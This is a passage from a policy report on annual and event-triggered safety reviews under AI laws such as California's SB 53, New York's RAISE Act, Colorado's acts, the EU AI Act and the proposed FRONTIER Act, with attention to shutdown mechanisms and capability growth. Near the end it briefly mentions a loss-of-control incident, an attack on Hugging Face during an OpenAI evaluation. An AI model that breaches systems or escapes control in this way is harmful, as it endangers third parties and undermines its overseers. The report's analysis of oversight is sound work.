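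An error about the rock went uncorrected in much the same way. In 2005 a departmental memorandum stated that the bedrock at the emergency spillway would not erode, although the attached drilling records showed deeply weathered areas. The federal regulator received the memorandum but apparently missed the contradiction. A 2009 study assumed that only the top 3 to 4 feet of the hillside could wash away, although one of its tables listed soil and weathered rock as deep as 36.5 feet. The 2014 team largely accepted the earlier conclusion.

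That team considered a failure of the chute much like the one that happened three years later, in 2017. It dismissed the possibility because the failure would not empty the reservoir, which was the kind of disaster it had been asked to look for. The 2017 failure did not empty the reservoir, but people had to evacuate their homes.

The department also relied too heavily on its regulators to find problems. The regulators had heavy workloads and few spillway specialists, and each approval made the next one easier to give. The department's reliance was understandable, though, because consultants and two regulators had repeatedly judged the dam safe.

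Auditors in Gujarat had faked results, but the Oroville investigators did not accuse the reviewers of doing so. Honest, independent reviewers can still repeat a mistake if they start from the previous report. However, a study of one accident can't show how many others the same reviews prevented.

The Independent Forensic Team recommended that periodic reviews go back to the original records rather than rely largely on earlier findings, compare the design with current practice, and use people with the right expertise. A developer's first review might correctly state that its shutdown command reaches every copy of a model. If later reviewers simply repeat that statement, it may no longer be true after the company adds two more cloud partners. The yearly review could stay short if someone rebuilt the list of copies from contracts and server records every few years.

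### The cost to small firms

A yearly review has some fixed costs, so it takes a larger share of a small firm's revenue. The SEC estimated that brokers' yearly work on their trading controls costs about $92,000 per firm, which is 4.6 percent of revenue for a company with $2 million in annual revenue and 0.0046 percent for one with $2 billion. Large companies may welcome a rule that their smaller rivals can't afford to follow.

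Other reviews cost less. A participant at a conference organised by Coglianese and Nash guessed that paperwork under the federal rule on chemical accidents took close to 100,000 hours of management time a year and cost tens of millions of dollars. A study presented there covered more than 15,000 chemical plants. The paperwork would average less than seven hours a year per plant across that many plants, and a total cost of $30 million would average about $2,000. These averages rest on one person's rough estimate, and they don't show the difference between a refinery with a safety department and a small plant whose owner fills in the forms. Coglianese and Nash also doubt that small and medium-sized firms can run management systems as sophisticated as those of multinationals.

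Legislators often set size thresholds, such as the $500 million revenue test in the proposed AI Kill Switch Act. A revenue threshold is reasonable for developers of frontier models, which are expensive to train. It is less suitable for deployers, because a small water utility can endanger a whole town. For them, a threshold based on what the AI controls would be better. The Massachusetts evidence also suggests that some companies will arrange to stay just below any threshold.

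Laws can also reduce the burden by accepting work that companies already do. Montana's law, which is in force, accepts federal plans, even ones that do not mention AI. A legislator could require a short supplement on how to disconnect the AI, what replaces it and when staff last tested both, and still spare companies most of the extra work. Accepting industry standards requires similar care, since trade associations may set them low enough for their weakest members to meet.

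Levine and colleagues found that inspections in California did no detectable damage to firms, which gives some support to those who think the burden is bearable. But an inspection may require less paperwork than a yearly review, and a study of existing workplaces leaves out any firms that regulation kept from starting. The objection about burden is therefore strongest for new companies with few staff and low-risk products, where a review also has the least harm to prevent.

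### Conditions under which reviews have worked

According to a model that Stavins and Miller describe, planning rules are likely to be cheaper than other kinds of regulation in four circumstances: when companies differ greatly, when the risk is hard to measure, when detailed rules would require the regulator to gather a lot of information, and when the size of the risk is uncertain. AI fits this description well. A hospital and a power company may use the same AI model in completely different ways, and a regulator could not write detailed instructions for both.

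When a risk is hard to measure, a poor review of it is also hard to recognise. The reform in Gujarat worked because a second team could measure emissions from the same chimney. An AI review should therefore include some results that an outsider can reproduce, such as how many minutes a shutdown takes to stop the last copy of a model, or whether the night shift can run the plant by hand. The rest of the review will depend on judgement, so it matters who chooses the reviewer and whether the reviewer sees the original evidence.

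The organisation also needs a reason to act on the findings. Some companies want to improve anyway, and one participant at Coglianese and Nash's conference had seen such companies get better results from management systems than those that adopted the systems under pressure. For the others, a regulator has to make ignoring problems worse for the company than fixing them. California's inspectors could fine employers, and Gujarat's regulator could close a plant.

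For the reviews to reduce harm, someone also has to use them. Before the trial, Gujarat's regulator only skimmed most audits because it believed they were inaccurate, so auditors had little reason to improve them. A state with two people to read 500 AI reviews a year would do better to check 25 thoroughly, chosen at random, than to skim them all.

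## Annual reviews in AI law

Since 1 January 2026, California has required large developers of frontier models to review their safety plans at least once a year. New York's almost identical duty begins on 1 January 2027. Colorado enacted a yearly review requirement for deployers in 2024 but repealed it before it took effect. The European Union's AI Act requires regular reviews of high-risk systems without fixing an interval, and that duty does not apply until December 2027. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, would add outside assessments of the largest developers every six months. None of these texts expressly requires reviewers to test an off-switch.

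### California's SB 1047 and SB 53

SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have imposed several yearly duties on developers in addition to its shutdown clause. Each year, a developer would have had to review its safety protocol to account for changes in the model's capabilities and in industry practice. From 2026, it would also have had to hire an outside auditor every year to check its compliance with the law. The chief technology officer or someone more senior would have had to sign a yearly statement to the attorney general explaining how they had verified compliance. That requirement would have made it hard to sign a certificate like Knight Capital's, which confirmed only that the firm had "processes".

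SB 53, now in force, kept the review but not the audit or the statement. The text in AGORA requires a large developer to "review and, as appropriate, update" its published safety framework at least once per year. The framework covers only catastrophic risks, in which a model could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. It would not cover a fault that sent a few emergency patients to the back of a queue.

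If the developer makes a material change to the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. If it changes nothing, the law does not require it to publish anything or keep a record of the review, so outsiders can't tell whether the review found no problems or never took place.

The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation when a developer fails to publish required documents, makes false statements, fails to report incidents or breaches its own framework. A missed review is not itself a listed violation, but skipping one would be a breach if the developer's framework promised a yearly review. The framework has to describe how the developer revisits and updates it, so most will probably contain such a promise, though a vaguely worded one would be hard to enforce.

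"Once per year" has the same ambiguity that NERC removed from its power-grid standards, so a developer could arguably leave almost two years between reviews.

SB 53 also requires risk reporting outside the annual review. Before releasing a new or substantially modified model, a large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, the developer must send the state's emergency services office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally.

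### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original RAISE Act in December 2025 and the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repeats California's review clause, including the 30-day deadline for publishing changes. The bill requires developers to review their frameworks every year but to update them only "as appropriate", although Wiley's alert describes the yearly update as mandatory.

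The final RAISE Act is weaker than earlier versions. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that a first violation can now cost a developer at most $1 million, down from $10 million, and that the limit for later violations is $3 million instead of $30 million. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* notes that the final act also left out the third-party audit included in earlier drafts. The act's list of violations has the same gap as California's.

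New York could close that gap more easily, because a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will administer the act and can write rules, including further reporting requirements. The office could require each developer to file a dated record of its review, even when the framework stays the same. California's law gives no agency a comparable general power over frameworks.

### Colorado's repealed reviews

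Colorado's 2024 AI Act applied to deployers, whereas the California and New York laws apply to developers. It covered "high-risk" systems that helped decide matters such as who got a job, a loan or a home. The National Law Review explains that the deployer, or a contractor, had to review each system at least annually to check that it was not causing algorithmic discrimination. HR Dive reported that the deployer also had to assess each system's impact every year and within 90 days of modifying it, although the act required the 90-day assessment only for deliberate and substantial modifications.

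Colorado's legislature first moved the act's start date from February to 30 June 2026, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*. In April 2026 the AI company xAI sued to stop the state from enforcing the act, mainly on free-speech grounds, and the US Justice Department moved to join the case. The state's attorney general agreed not to enforce the act until the state had finished its rules or amended the act, according to Alston & Bird.

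Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement for the Colorado AI Act on 14 May. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) gives its start date as 1 January 2027, unless xAI's lawsuit delays it. The new act, the Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning the Use of Automated Decision-Making Technology in Consequential Decisions*, rewrites the whole of the old part of the code. It drops the yearly impact assessments and the risk-management programme, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*. It also drops the yearly reviews. Deployers must instead tell people about the technology, explain decisions, correct errors and let people ask for a human review, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026). They must still keep records for three years.

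A human review of one decision is a poor substitute for a yearly review of the system. Suppose a hiring tool rejects 30 percent of women and 20 percent of equally qualified men. Each woman who appeals sees only her own case, and a reviewer may find a plausible reason for every rejection. Someone has to compare a year's results to notice the difference. Deployers must keep records that might make this comparison possible, but the new act no longer requires them to make it.

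No deployer ever had to complete a yearly review under the 2024 act, so Colorado provides no evidence about whether such reviews work. Its experience does show how hard it was to keep a broad duty on deployers, who include employers, landlords and banks as well as technology companies.

### The European rules

Article 9 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to run a risk-management process throughout the system's life, with "regular systematic review and updating". The provider must take account of what it learns once the system is in use. A substantial modification generally requires a new assessment of whether the system complies with the act. These duties begin on the same postponed dates as the stop-button rule in Article 14.

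The law sets no fixed interval for reviews, which suits its coverage of systems as different as a lift's safety controller and a program that screens job applicants. But this lets providers decide what "regular" means, and a regulator would have to argue that two years was too long for a particular system. For most companies, the maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, which is much higher than California's.

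The act deals with the most powerful general-purpose models separately. Their developers can show that they comply by following the July 2025 General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the Commission. Signing is voluntary. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

The safety chapter requires signatories to assess their frameworks every 12 months, or sooner if they have reason to think the framework is no longer adequate or they are not following it. Its examples include a material change in how the company develops models, a serious incident or near miss, and a safeguard that has become less effective. The assessment must cover both adequacy and adherence, so it combines what earlier sections called a review and an audit, though the company can do both itself.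 The company must record updates to the framework in a change log and send each update to the EU's AI Office within five business days.

The code also generally requires signatories to update a separate risk report for each of their most capable models on the market at least every six months.

### The FRONTIER Act

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) in July 2026. The bill, which has not become law, would restore much of what California dropped. Each year, a large developer would have to review its framework and hire an independent auditor to check whether the developer was following it. A developer counts as large if, over the previous 36 months, it and its affiliates had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development.

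The auditor could not have a financial interest in the developer, and its fee could not depend on the result. The developer would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. Missing a review would itself be a violation, with a penalty of up to $1 million for each day it continued.

A company could still pass this kind of audit by perfectly following a bad framework. The bill therefore adds a second check for "very large" developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period. They would have to hire an independent verification organization, licensed by the Commerce Department, to judge whether the framework and safeguards were adequate. The verifier would choose how often to report but would have to do so at least every six months. The developer would have 14 days to respond to its recommendations,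 and the verifier would have another seven days to say whether the response was good enough.

The verifier would have to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. That is much harder than checking whether a switch stops a model within ten minutes, and honest verifiers could easily disagree.

Two further provisions deal with changes between scheduled reports:

- If new information, new capabilities or a material change to a model undermined an earlier favourable finding, the verifier would have seven days to report this to the developer and the Commerce Department.
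- An official at the department could order an extra assessment at any time, for instance after a serious incident or a substantial modification.

The bill also connects reviews with shutdowns. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then issue an emergency order suspending or restricting the model. EU authorities will be able to order a company to withdraw a high-risk system that breaks the AI Act, but SB 53 and the RAISE Act provide only for fines.

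The developer would still choose and pay its verifier, the arrangement that produced false reports in Gujarat. The bill partly makes up for this by requiring the department to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer had failed to act. But the bill would also protect licensed verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, except where wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Losing a licence would be a much milder penalty for a large consultancy than for a firm that only does verification.

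| Text | Status, December 2026 | Fixed interval | Events that also require action | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | Yearly review, audit and compliance statement | Assessment before use or release | Yearly auditor |
| California SB 53 | In force | Yearly review; internal-use summaries, normally every three months | New or substantially modified model | Not required |
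| New York RAISE Act | Enacted; applies from January 2027 | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | Not required |
| Colorado AI Act of 2024 | Repealed before it took effect | Yearly review and impact assessment | Substantial modification | Not required |
| Colorado act of 2026 | Enacted; applies from January 2027 | No yearly review | No comparable duty | Not required |
| EU AI Act, Article 9 | Enacted; applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | "Regular" | Information from use; substantial modification | Depends on the system |
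| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary; in use | 12 months; six for reports on leading models | Material change, serious incident, weakened safeguard | Required for some model evaluations |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill in the House | Yearly review and audit; six-monthly assessment of the largest developers | New information or capabilities; order from the Commerce Department | Auditor; licensed verifier |

### A shrinking threshold

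SB 53, the RAISE Act and the FRONTIER Act all define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated in August 2026 that developers may be getting at least ten times more from each unit of training computation every year. If that continued, a developer could use about 2 × 10²⁵ operations next year to match a model that needs 2 × 10²⁶ today. The new model would fall below the threshold, so none of the three texts would require a framework for it.

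California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definitions, but only the legislature can change them. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials would review the thresholds at least every two years and could only raise them. Allowing only increases makes sense if the concern is that the law will cover too many harmless models as computing gets cheaper, but it would not help if dangerous models fell below the thresholds.

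### The NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001

SB 53 and the RAISE Act require developers to explain how they incorporate national and international standards into their frameworks, but neither law names any. Colorado's repealed act named NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and ISO/IEC 42001. Montana's policy requirement refers to both, though with an apparent misprint.

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, is voluntary and divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Under "govern", an organisation should plan periodic reviews of its risk management and decide how often to hold them, as NIST gives no interval. Under "manage", it should have mechanisms, with people responsible for them, to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" a system whose performance or results are inconsistent with its intended use. The framework also covers retiring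 systems safely.

The NIST framework is closer to Montana's dropped clause than anything in the Montana code. A utility that followed the framework properly would have both a way to disconnect its AI and a schedule for reviewing its plans. But Montana requires the utility only to consider such a framework, and NIST does not say how quickly the utility should be able to disconnect the AI or how to test the disconnection.

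ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets out how an organisation should manage its AI systems as a whole. It requires internal audits, reviews by senior management and risk assessments "at planned intervals", as well as new risk assessments when significant changes occur. None of its listed controls specifically covers emergency shutdown.

Unlike the NIST framework, ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard that companies can be certified against. Certification bodies normally check at least once a year that a company still meets the standard, and fully reassess it every three years. Certified companies therefore get an outside review even where the law doesn't require one. But the auditor checks the management system, so a company with well-documented review meetings could pass even if it had never tested its shutdown mechanism.

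### The first year of SB 53

By early December 2026, the law had been in force for just over 11 months, so a developer that published its framework when the law took effect may not have reached its first review deadline. The emergency services office's first public summary of incidents is not due until 2027. No penalty for a missed or inadequate yearly review appears to have been announced.

Some developers revised their policies anyway. In February 2026 Anthropic published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary document separate from the framework it wrote for SB 53. The company added regular risk reports and a public list of safety goals, but dropped its commitment to pause training unilaterally if its safeguards fell short. It argued that a pause by one company would achieve little if less careful rivals continued. Microsoft also issued a 2026 version of the framework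 for its own models.

Anthropic's change shows that a review can weaken a policy. SB 53 would require a developer to publish its reasons for making such a change to the framework the law requires, but nobody has to accept them. Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier could report that the new version was inadequate. Publishing the reasons still has some value, because customers, journalists and legislators can compare the two versions and object.

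In the first public dispute about compliance, in February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's own framework required. OpenAI replied that the framework required them only for models that could also act autonomously over long periods. A regulator can't easily enforce a framework when the company that wrote it is also the best authority on what it means. An outside reviewer could have asked about this requirement and had the wording clarified before the release.

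Independent assessments have found gaps in the frameworks. The Future of Life Institute criticizes how companies govern themselves, citing missing audits and unclear decision authority. The Institute for Progress notes that neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires developers to disclose anything specifically about using AI to automate AI research, which the institute considers an uncertain but potentially serious source of risk.

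The institute also points out that neither law would have required OpenAI to disclose the attack on Hugging Face. Both laws count a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the breach injured nobody. The FRONTIER Act's definition has no such condition. The definition of an incident affects reviews as well as reports if a rule requires a new review after every incident.

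### How much changes in a year

The Institute for Progress reports that AI capabilities are doubling roughly every seven months in software engineering and every five months in cybersecurity. At those rates, capabilities would multiply by about 3.3 and 5.3 respectively over 12 months, so a framework that a developer reviewed in January could be badly out of date by December.

The doubling is in the length of the tasks that models can complete. Researchers estimate how long each task takes a human expert, then find the length at which a model succeeds with a given probability. The institute's software figure comes from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which used a 50 percent chance of success on 228 tasks, mainly in software and AI research. METR's trend for 2019 to 2025 is a doubling every 196 days, or about six and a half months, which is a 3.6-fold increase per year.

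The institute's cybersecurity figure is close to that of the UK's AI Security Institute, whose *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates a doubling time of 4.7 months from late 2024 to February 2026, at an 80 percent chance of success. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, used METR's method with ten security professionals and found slower growth, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

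| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in six months | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, 2019–2025 (METR) | 196 days | 1.9 times | 3.6 times |
| Software, since 2023 (METR) | 131 days | 2.6 times | 6.9 times |
| Software, since 2024 (METR) | 89 days | 4.1 times | 17 times |
| Hacking, since late 2024 (AISI) | 4.7 months | 2.4 times | 5.9 times |
| Hacking, since 2019 (Lyptus) | 9.8 months | 1.5 times | 2.3 times |
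| Hacking, since 2024 (Lyptus) | 5.7 months | 2.1 times | 4.3 times |

The range is wide, partly because the measurements are less reliable for long tasks, which matter most. METR had 31 tasks that take a person eight hours or more, but had timed people on only five. AISI had six tasks of that length. It also limited how much text each model could process per task, because without the limit the best models succeeded too often for it to calculate a task length. Two models it tested after February exceeded its trend, but it could not tell whether they marked a new trend.

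A model does not become six times as dangerous when it can complete tasks six times as long. The hacking tasks took place in isolated test systems, and real networks may have defenders. The Institute for Progress also notes that Epoch AI saw no recent acceleration in general capabilities as of August 2026, whereas Anthropic's own benchmarks showed one. Even without acceleration, a doubling of task length every few months is enough to make a yearly review out of date.

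Suppose a developer's January review finds that its best model reliably completes hacking tasks that take an expert one hour, and the developer chooses its safeguards accordingly. At AISI's February rate, its best model would handle tasks of almost six hours by the following January. The safeguards might still work, but the earlier review would provide little evidence that they did. If the developer held reviews every six months, its best model would handle tasks of about two and a half hours by the next review.

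AISI's estimate itself went out of date quickly. In November 2025 AISI estimated the doubling time at eight months, and three months later at 4.7 months. A developer that had used the first figure to plan for the coming year would have expected task lengths to grow by a factor of 2.8, rather than the 5.9 implied by the second.

These figures matter mainly for the parts of a framework that depend on what a model can do, such as danger thresholds, safeguards and the tests that trigger them. A list of the people who can order a shutdown goes out of date when somebody leaves, however capable the model is. Reviewing that list once a year may be about right if the company also has a rule like NERC's 60-day deadline for updating the plan after a change in staff.

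### Reviews tied to events

The obvious remedy is a review before each new model. SB 53 and the RAISE Act already require large developers to publish risk assessments at that point, but those assessments cover the model rather than the framework, which is the subject of the yearly review. A developer could therefore assess ten new models in a year against thresholds it had not reconsidered since the first.

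Lawmakers also have to decide what counts as a new model. After AISI had tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, it received a later version that completed a simulated attack no model had finished before. A review triggered only by a new model name would have missed that improvement. California leaves developers to explain in their frameworks how they decide when a modification is substantial. The FRONTIER Act would require the Commerce Department to write criteria.

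Even good criteria can miss gradual change. If task length doubles every five months through weekly updates, each update adds only about 3.2 percent. No single update looks substantial, but together they multiply the length by more than five in a year. A developer can avoid this by comparing each update with the last fully reviewed version instead of the previous week's. With a 50 percent limit on growth since that version, weekly updates at this rate would trigger a review after about three months.

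Some important changes don't involve the developer's own model. A rival may publish weights that let attackers defeat a safeguard, or researchers may discover a new way around it. The Code of Practice covers such cases because its test is whether the safeguards still work, whatever the cause of any failure. The FRONTIER Act would have an outside verifier make this assessment, who has less reason than the developer to decide that a troubling discovery is immaterial.

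A fixed yearly review date remains useful because every event trigger depends on somebody noticing the event and admitting that it matters. OpenAI's staff saw warning signs weeks before the attack on Hugging Face but let the evaluation continue. A rule requiring a review after a "material" change would have depended on similar judgements. A yearly deadline applies whatever staff decide, and a regulator can tell that a company has missed it without first proving what its managers knew.

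The annual deadline also covers systems that nobody is changing. If a water utility runs the same AI for years, there may be no new model or incident to prompt it to check its fallback, even though the fallback might be getting worse every month.

The main argument against combining scheduled reviews with triggered ones is the workload. A developer that updates its models every week can't hold 52 full reviews a year, and staff required to do so would soon start copying the previous review. The developer can instead run automatic tests on every update, re-examine the affected safeguards when a result crosses a preset limit, and hold a full review once a year. If an incident forces a full review in May, the next could be due the following May, so the company would not have to repeat the work in December.
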